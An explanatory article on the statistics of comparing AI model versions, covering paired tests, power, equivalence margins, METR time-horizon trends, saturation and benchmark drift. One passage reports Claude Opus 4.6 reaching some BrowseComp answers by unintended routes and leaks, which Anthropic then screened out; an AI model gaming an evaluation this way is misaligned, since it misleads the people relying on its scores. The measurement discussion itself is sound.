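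An average score can hide what a model can solve over repeated attempts, as Wang shows with an invented example. One model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% to 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, as with formal proofs, the first model will eventually solve every task with repeated attempts, while the second will still solve only half. The average is the right measure for someone who will use the first answer they get.

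### Related tasks and small tests

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. If a model misreads the passage, it may get all the questions wrong, so ten related questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. To compare two versions, the tester takes each task's −1, 0 or +1, subtracts the overall average, and adds up the results within each group. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared group totals, divided by N. Losses that occur together make the group totals larger, which raises the standard error. For scores of individual Anthropic models, the adjustment raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which contains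 the same mathematics problems in several languages.

The exact McNemar test has the same problem. Suppose the 1,000 tasks were 200 problems in five languages each, and all five versions of a problem always flipped together. The 60 losses and 40 gains would then be 12 losses and 8 gains, and the p-value would rise from 0.03 to 0.25.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much less reliable a score becomes when many problems share a source. When 100 mathematics problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. There, 40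 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu studied single scores, so the effect of grouping on a paired difference could be smaller or larger, depending on whether an update's gains and losses cluster by group. Correcting for groups after the test also works poorly when there are few groups. With ten templates, resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true value only 85% of the time. Qiu proposes estimating the variation between groups from earlier results on the same benchmark.

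The usual 95% interval is unreliable on small benchmarks because it assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which holds only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. The intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer tasks. If a version solves all 20 tasks in a test, the usual method gives a standard error of zero, as if its true accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% in that case.

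For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the correlation between the models. Wang is less worried and considers the errors with 100 questions significant only for extreme probabilities.

The exact McNemar test does not need the normal approximation, which can be inaccurate even on a large benchmark. The relevant sample is the number of tasks whose result changed between versions, and that number can be tiny. If a version loses five tasks out of 1,000 and gains none, the normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.013, but the exact value is 0.031.

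### How many tasks a comparison needs

Testers can calculate in advance whether a benchmark is large enough. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true difference d, and 80% of them exceed d − 0.84 standard errors. To detect the change 80% of the time, d must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Substituting √(flip rate / N) for the standard error and solving for N gives

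N = 7.84 × flip rate / d²

| Flip rate | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,400 tasks | 590 tasks | impossible |
| 10% | 7,800 tasks | 2,000 tasks | 310 tasks |
| 20% | 15,700 tasks | 3,900 tasks | 630 tasks |
| 40% | 31,400 tasks | 7,800 tasks | 1,250 tasks |

If only 3% of the answers flip, the score can't change by 5 points. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks. If 20% of the answers flip, then with one run of each version you can reliably detect changes as small as about 5.6 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and about 10 points on the 164 tasks of HumanEval.

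Tests with less power can still detect real changes, but whether they do depends more on luck. If the large Llama's true loss was 0.29 points, Kübler and colleagues' pooled test had about a 64% chance of detecting it, by their power formula.

Repeated answers lower the requirement by reducing prediction noise. In an illustration by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. (The calculation contains a slip in the covariance term, and his stated assumptions actually give 12.8 and 6.8.)

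Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to shorten the test: drop tasks that are unlikely to flip. They had the small Llama answer all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions ten times and found 5,604 on which its result never varied. Removing these cut the test almost in half but kept 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit working memory. A score on the reduced set no longer measures overall accuracy. The method is also riskier for a new release than for a compressed copy, because retraining can break tasks that the old version always solved.

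### When a test finds no drop

A developer's report of "no significant regression" is not evidence that any regression is small, because the developer may have run only a small test. With 20 tasks, almost no change would reach statistical significance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) objects on these grounds to using McNemar tests, including the version by Kübler and colleagues, to support claims that compression is nearly lossless.

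An equivalence test can provide evidence that two versions perform about equally well. The tester first states a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to rule out a drop as large as the margin and the other to rule out a rise that large. The versions count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. A developer who worries only about losses can run just the test for a drop.

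The comparison with 160 losses and 140 gains showed no significant drop, and its 90% interval runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. If the tester had set a margin of 3 points, the result would be inconclusive, because the interval includes losses larger than 3 points. With a margin of 5 points, the versions would pass as equivalent. A tester who picks the margin after seeing the data can therefore get either answer.

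*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) handles this problem well. For each null result, it reports the smallest equivalence margin the result would satisfy. It calls these margins exclusion bounds because nobody had fixed them beforehand. They rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. Where a bound is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive.

A difference can also be significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared how 12 models performed in each language. Four models showed a significant difference on McNemar tests, of at most 4.8 points, but all 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin made sense there because it matched the benchmark's difficulty bands, but few customers would accept a 10-point loss from an update.

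Showing that two versions differ by less than a given margin takes about as many tasks as detecting a difference of that size. If two versions are equally accurate and 20% of the answers flip, it takes about 17,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that they are within 1 point of each other. If 3% flip, about 2,600 tasks are enough. It is therefore practical to show that a change in serving software shifts accuracy by less than a point, but few benchmarks are large enough to show this for a new release, which flips more answers.

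### Losses behind a rising average

Some tasks can get worse even when there is firm evidence that the average rose. Sheng and Lu counted the correct answers lost on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions in five updates across four families of open-weight models. The gains below are calculated from their counts and the change in accuracy.

| Update | Change in accuracy | Correct before | Lost | Gained (approx.) |
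|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29%) | 430 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) | 260 |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28%) | 290 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27%) | 520 |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (25%) | 640 |

The share of correct answers lost hardly varies, although the change in accuracy ranges from a slight fall to a rise of 14 points. Qwen3's gain is probably real, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.01, but it got more than a quarter of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly wrong. Llama 3.1's small fall could easily be due to chance, with a p-value of about 0.23, even though more than 500 answers flipped.

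Some of the lost answers must have been lucky guesses, because the models picked an option without reasoning first. Losses were much rarer on grade-school mathematics problems that the models had to work through, where Qwen3 lost 31 (2.6%) of Qwen2.5's 1,196 correct answers. But on a harder set of mathematics problems, which the models also worked through, Llama 3.1 lost 20% of the answers that Llama 3 had got right, even though it scored 23.6 points higher.

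Each model answered each question once, so a question that only the old version got right may also be one it would have missed on a second try. To address this, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) had two pairs of models answer 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. It counted a question as changed only if the success rate shifted by more than the variation between repeated answers could plausibly explain. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, performance reliably improved on 306 questions and reliably worsened on 254, with a net gain of 2.8 points.

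For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared this method with a single answer per question. Of the 329 questions where the single answer flipped between right and wrong, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten answers. The single-answer comparison also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, usually because the success rate had moved without crossing the line between mostly right and mostly wrong. Some of the tasks that appear lost in one run may therefore not be real losses. To confirm them, a tester should run both versions again on those tasks. The original results overstate the loss because the tester picked tasks where the old version had succeeded and the new one had failed.

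Cacioli found Llama 3.1 about 1.6 points better than Llama 3, while Sheng and Lu found it 0.6 points worse on the same benchmark. The two studies used different questions, prompts and sampling settings, and Cacioli ran compressed copies of the models. Because so many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, modest differences in the setup may be enough to reverse the sign of a small average change.

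The losses can also be concentrated in one subject. In Cacioli's data, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen3 improved in economics, psychology and physics but got worse in law. A law firm that chose Qwen3 for its higher average would have ended up with a model that was worse at legal questions.

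## Fitting a trend across many releases

People who argue about whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down compare many releases rather than just two consecutive versions. They usually score each release on a common scale, plot the scores against the release dates and fit a line.

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, which rates a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks it can complete. METR published its latest estimates on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

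### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person 3 seconds. One of the hardest, making a financial program run 30 times faster on a graphics processor, takes 8 hours. The team timed professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

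For each model, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the probability of success p from the length of the task t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The fit chooses h and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

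horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

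The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

If the date is in days, b is the number of doublings per day and 1/b is the doubling time.

### A doubling time by hand

Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2's time horizon at 2 seconds and o3's at 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings (log₂ 3,300). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 2,253 days after it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, so the horizon doubled every 193 days on average.

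The line fitted to all 12 frontier models gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The two-point estimate is shorter because o3 lies above the line.

An error in one model's time horizon has little effect on a doubling time estimated over six years, but a large effect on one estimated over a few months. If o3's true horizon were half as long, the six-year estimate would be 211 days instead of 193. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, which implies a doubling time of 60 days. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a doubling time anywhere from more than two years to about 20 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises both models' horizons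 together. For the same reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend line more than any single point on it.

### Choices that change the slope

Published doubling times differ widely, mostly because they cover different periods. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) compared single years. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* collected METR's own figures in February 2026 and added estimates based only on models that set a new record.

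| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 only | 143 days |
| ryan_greenblatt | January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| METR, February 2026 | all | 183 days |
| METR, February 2026 | from 2023 | 123 days (interval 100 to 149) |
| *AGI Progress Journal* | record-setters from 2024 | 100 days |
| *AGI Progress Journal* | last six months | 45.5 days |
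| METR, November 2026, as Faisal reports it | not stated | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

Later start dates generally give shorter doubling times, as you would expect if progress were accelerating, but they also leave fewer models to fit. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, and they put little confidence in the trend for those years.

A trend fitted to seven models can be very uncertain, especially if they were released within a short period. Suppose the true doubling time is 4 months and individual models typically land half a doubling above or below the trend line. If the seven releases are evenly spaced over 15 months, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 2.9 to 6.5 months. If they are spread over only 6 months, the interval runs from 2 months to more than 10 years. An estimate like 45.5 days for the last half-year is therefore almost worthless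 as a measure of the underlying rate.

The trend also depends on which models are included. METR fits its trend to frontier models, those among the best at release. A model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record, and one with an unlucky score may drop out, so a line through record-setters sits a little too high. The line also can't go down, because a company's new flagship is left out if it does worse than its predecessor. A frontier trend therefore can't reveal regressions in one company's products. Some models are also missing because METR has no measurements for them. Its May 2026 update had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already withdrawn the original GPT-3, so Kwa and colleagues tested a substitute that OpenAI described as equivalent and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

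METR also tries to get the best performance from each release by picking a suitable scaffold for each model and checking afterwards that the model had enough tokens. The line therefore tracks what the best models can do when spending isn't held constant. If newer models make good use of longer and more expensive runs, part of the slope comes from higher spending. Somebody with a fixed budget would need a second line, fitted with the cost per task held constant.

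Changing the tasks can move the slope as well, as METR (2026) found when it revised its suite that January.

### The curve and the clock

In March 2026, after a mistake was found in the curve-fitting software, METR published a note on how much its modelling assumptions affect the results. The software had used regularisation, a common technique for discouraging extreme fits, to penalise large values of β. This made every curve too shallow. For a strong model, which succeeds at most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. For a weak model, it was too short.

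Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, which equals about a month of progress at one doubling every four months. Because recent models' estimates fell the most, the trend also became slightly less steep.

Fitting a logistic curve can also lower a model's estimated horizon when its results improve. METR showed this by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, which reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower and move the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised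 their 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the rest. The best predictions came from giving all models the same β. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They then improved on the shared-β model by dropping its assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. When they let the data determine the relationship, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

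Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results, they nearly matched METR's published horizons. METR's trend line may therefore track models' ability better than it tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human time.

Human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where nobody succeeded, researchers guess the length, and METR estimates that 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of 4. With errors this large, the longest task times are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that it can't rule out zero effect.

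An error that multiplies all the human task times by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. Since log₂(2h) = 1 + log₂ h, doubling every horizon raises the trend line by one without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

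An error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. They got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. The SWE-bench times are estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code would take. Compared with the times of METR's contractors, these estimates are especially low for the easiest tasks, so weak models got horizons that were too short and the trend line became too steep. ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which outsiders can't yet test.

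### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The same S-shaped curve explains saturation. Suppose a benchmark has 200 equally difficult tasks and each new version gains one unit of ability, where ability is the logarithm of the odds of success.

| Ability | Score | Gain in score | Standard error of score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
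| 0 | 50% | – | 3.5 points | 0.14 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.87 |

Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 1, so progress appears to level off in a plot of the scores alone. The slope of the score p against ability is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and less than 0.01 at 99%.

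The last two columns show why intervals widen near the ceiling. The score's standard error shrinks, but converting it to a standard error for ability means dividing by p(1 − p), which gives 1/√(N p(1 − p)). The result is six times larger in the bottom row than in the top one. At 99%, the estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on two wrong answers out of 200.

METR's task suite was close to saturation in 2026. According to Cotra, it contained 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrained the far end of the curve, and a handful of tasks could change the result drastically. When METR excluded its public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks at which the model excelled.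 In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Saturation can exaggerate an extrapolated horizon, even though it hides gains in a raw score. METR added much longer tasks for the November update.

A stricter scoring rule can also leave more room for scores to rise. For example, the tester can give credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly on every one of several tries.

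Counting a question as correct only when all of five tries are right widens the gap between models' scores. Suppose one version answers each question correctly 96% of the time and another 98%, independently on each try. Under this rule they score 82% and 90%, so a gap of 2 points becomes one of 9. Most of the extra statistical power comes from the additional tries, and averaging them would distinguish the two versions about as well. The rule is more useful as a measure of reliability, which matters to anyone who can't check each answer. But if a series switches from single tries to this rule partway through, scores will drop at that point even if the models are no worse.

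### When a trend speeds up or slows down

A claim of acceleration says that the line has a bend in it. One can write it as

log₂ h = a + b × D + c × max(0, D − D₀)

where D is the release date and D₀ the date of the supposed change. The slope is b before D₀ and b + c afterwards. A speed-up means that c is positive, and the evidence for it is an interval for c that excludes zero. The common scale and consistent settings that any trend needs must hold on both sides of D₀. The analyst should also have a reason for D₀ other than the look of the chart, since trying every possible date and keeping the most impressive bend will produce false alarms.

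By this standard, the change from "every four months" to "every 3.6 months" in news reports is not evidence of faster growth. 3.6 months is about 110 days, well inside the interval of 100 to 149 days that METR already had for models from 2023 onwards. There is better evidence that growth has been faster since 2023 or 2024 than in earlier years, though it built up gradually. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate. In the revised version, which includes o3, they found it was about 20% faster.

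Forecasts are a useful check because nobody can adjust them afterward to fit the result. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours, to allow for a faster recent trend, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, reached the top of her range a month before the year ended. The newer tasks make the comparison inexact, but the choice of start date can't easily explain a horizon about twice as long as the old trend implied.

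A claim that progress has slowed also requires checking whether the test still had room for the models to improve, because flat scores at 97% are compatible with any rate of progress. METR has a related objection to fitting a trend that eventually levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously.

Even a well-established bend in the time horizon trend may not reflect a change in how fast ability is improving. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that statements about speed require an interval scale, one whose steps all represent equal amounts, like degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability provides one. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes supports his argument, because a model crossing it would appear to accelerate without improving any faster. The claim that horizons on METR's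 tasks are doubling more quickly is well defined and unaffected by this problem, but the broader claim that AI is improving faster needs support from other measures.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used an index that combines many benchmarks. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check the whole argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, Anthropic's own policy sets testable criteria for such a claim. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must reach twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed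 much to its research, and AI, rather than more computing power, must be a plausible cause.

The strongest evidence against generalising from METR's tasks comes from work that no program can grade. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam had to reconstruct the METR-style figures from the combined index because METR had not measured the models. Even a large gap is not evidence about the rate of progress if it stays constant. His more relevant finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October.

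METR's own November update gives similar evidence. One of its open-ended tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result shows a weakness, but it can't reveal a trend, because a test that every model fails is as insensitive to improvement as one that every model passes.

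## When the test itself is revised

Scores on a trend line are comparable only if they mean the same thing at every date. But the people who run benchmarks keep changing them. They add harder tasks once models reach the maximum score, delete broken tasks, and repair graders. Benchmark drift is a change in what a benchmark measures while its name stays the same.

A benchmark can also change without anyone deciding to change it. A programming task may download a software library whose latest release no longer works with the rest of the task, or send the model to a web page that has since moved. The model then fails for reasons unrelated to its ability, while the benchmark's published description stays the same.

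Most repairs to a test are small. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its screening for answers that the model had reached by an unintended route on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. For the single-agent score, it found three more such answers and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent score, it found 11, blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it had for the single-agent score, the drop would have been about 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

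Test names can also mislead readers. Anthropic (2026) had to correct every mention of "OSWorld" in the same model's system card to "OSWorld-Verified", a revised edition of that test of computer use. Before the correction, a reader could easily have compared the score with older results from the original. Even a revised edition may need further repairs. SWE-bench Verified is a screened selection from an older benchmark, yet it still contains flawed tests.

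### A better model with a lower score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and its designers add 100 harder ones because models are doing too well.

| | 100 original tasks | 100 added tasks | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Version B | 85% | 45% | 65% |

If the developer tested A before the expansion and B after it, the published scores are 80% and 65%. B appears to have lost 15 points, although it does better on both halves of the test. If w is the share of original tasks in the new test,

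new score = w × score on the original tasks + (1 − w) × score on the added tasks.

For B, that is 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 45 = 65. In the sum from the first section, the 15-point drop is a 5-point gain in ability, measured on the original tasks, plus a 20-point loss from the change of test.

Deleting tasks usually raises a model's score. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible because their graders reject every answer, a model that solves 72 scores 72%. Once the designers delete those 10, the same model scores 80%.

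In April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a set of tests called BridgeBench, used this kind of comparison to accuse Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude Opus 4.6. It posted on X that the model's score on its hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up, had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. It called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, replied that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, as VentureBeat reported. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%. Users of X made the same objection in a note attached to the post.

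Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* that most of even that small difference came from one extra fabrication, and that BridgeMind had not repeated the runs. Neither article explains why the first run appears as 83.3% in BridgeMind's post and 87.6% in Calcraft's, so the two figures may come from different measures. Either way, the model must have averaged roughly 65% on the 24 added tasks, which is enough to explain the fall. The lower rank would be informative only if the models above Opus 4.6 had also taken all 30 tasks.

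The rebuttal shows that BridgeMind had no good evidence of a decline, but it doesn't rule one out, because one run of six tasks could reveal only a very large drop. Later that month Anthropic acknowledged engineering mistakes that had made its programming tool Claude Code worse, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

### Running the old model again, or keeping only the shared tasks

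Linking means placing scores from two different tests on one scale. The most direct way is to run the old model on the new test and subtract:

change = new-test score of B − new-test score of A.

In the invented example this gives 65 − 55, a gain of 10 points. This is the simplest method, and it needs no assumptions about how hard the tasks are. But it requires access to version A, so it can't be used if version A is a closed model that the developer has withdrawn. Even when a very old model is still available, it may not be able to use the tools that a modern scaffold offers.

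Calcraft compared both versions on the shared tasks only. In the example, that gives 85 − 80, a gain of 5 points. This works for a retired model if the tester kept its result for each task, not just the average.

A comparison limited to tasks that appear in both editions of the test depends on which tasks the designers kept. If these are mainly easy, both models may score near the maximum, leaving little room to show a difference. Old tasks have also had more time to leak into training data, which favours the newer model. If the designers have rewritten a task's instructions or repaired its grader, the tester has to regrade the old answers or drop the task, even though its ID hasn't changed.

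An identical question can also become easier or harder because of what surrounds it. The best-known case comes from American schools.

### The 1986 reading scores

Congress requires the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) to test a national sample of American pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. The 1986 results showed a steep fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the officials in charge did not believe the result because 13-year-olds' reading scores and scores in other subjects looked normal, and neither the states nor commercial test publishers had seen a similar drop. The officials held back the results while they looked for a cause. They even considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the pupils.

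Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out changes in how NAEP gave the test. They also could not estimate the effect of those changes from their data, because the pupils and the test had both changed between 1984 and 1986.

A panel of outside experts favoured changes in the test as the explanation for the declines. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that NAEP had given the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had asked pupils more questions about their background. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, thought the declines were real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the shift away from phonics. The panel's chairman answered that curricula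 do not change that fast.

More analysis of the old data could not settle the disagreement, so NAEP collected new data. In 1988 it gave the 1984 test and the 1986 test to separate samples of pupils, a design called a bridge. If comparable groups take two tests at the same time and score differently, the tests must be the cause. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) used the bridge to separate changes in pupils' reading ability from the effect of changing the test. Reading ability had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. The rest of the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick (1992) identified changes in the order and context of the questions as part of the cause.

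So Chall was right that ability had dropped, but it had dropped by far less than the published amount. According to the report, the results were still not fully understood, and NAEP left 1986 out of its trend. The report's conclusion, "When measuring change, do not change the measure," became a maxim among testing specialists. The report also recommended that NAEP use new questions to measure long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments (Rothman, 1990, *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*).

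NAEP largely followed the maxim. It states that its long-term trend test kept essentially the same reading passages and questions from 1984 until at least 2004. Alongside it, NAEP ran a main assessment with separate scales. A test that stays the same gradually reflects less of what schools teach. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the tests, notes that the two tests' trend lines do not quite match where they overlap.

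Developers of AI benchmarks can't simply freeze a test, because models may saturate it within months. They can more easily copy NAEP's bridge between the old and new tests. NAEP needed separate groups of pupils, because a child who has taken one test is tired or practised when taking the next. A model with fixed weights keeps no memory of the first test, so the same version can take both.

### Putting many tests on one scale

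If the old model is gone and the two tests share no tasks, a tester can still link them through other models that took both. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses this form of it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as the one METR uses for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from the models' scores rather than from how long people take. In the original theory, the formula gives the probability of answering a single question correctly.

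Rearranging the formula gives C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α, where p is the score. Suppose version A, which its developer has since retired, scored 70% on an old test, and version B scored 60% on a new one. A third model, M, took both tests and scored 80% on the old one and 40% on the new one. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

1. On the old test, A's capability comes out at 0.85 and M's at 1.39.
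2. M scored 40% on the new test, so that test's difficulty must be 0.41 above M's capability, or 1.79.
3. B scored 60% on the new test, so its capability is 0.41 above that difficulty, or 2.20.

B is therefore 1.35 units more capable than A. The formula also predicts that A would have scored about 28% on the new test, so B is a large improvement even though the reported score fell from 70% to 60%.

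The estimate of B's lead depends entirely on M. If M's developer had tuned it for the new kind of task and it had scored 50%, the new test would look easier and B's estimated lead would shrink to 0.94. Using more models to link the tests makes the link more reliable, unless they all share the same bias.

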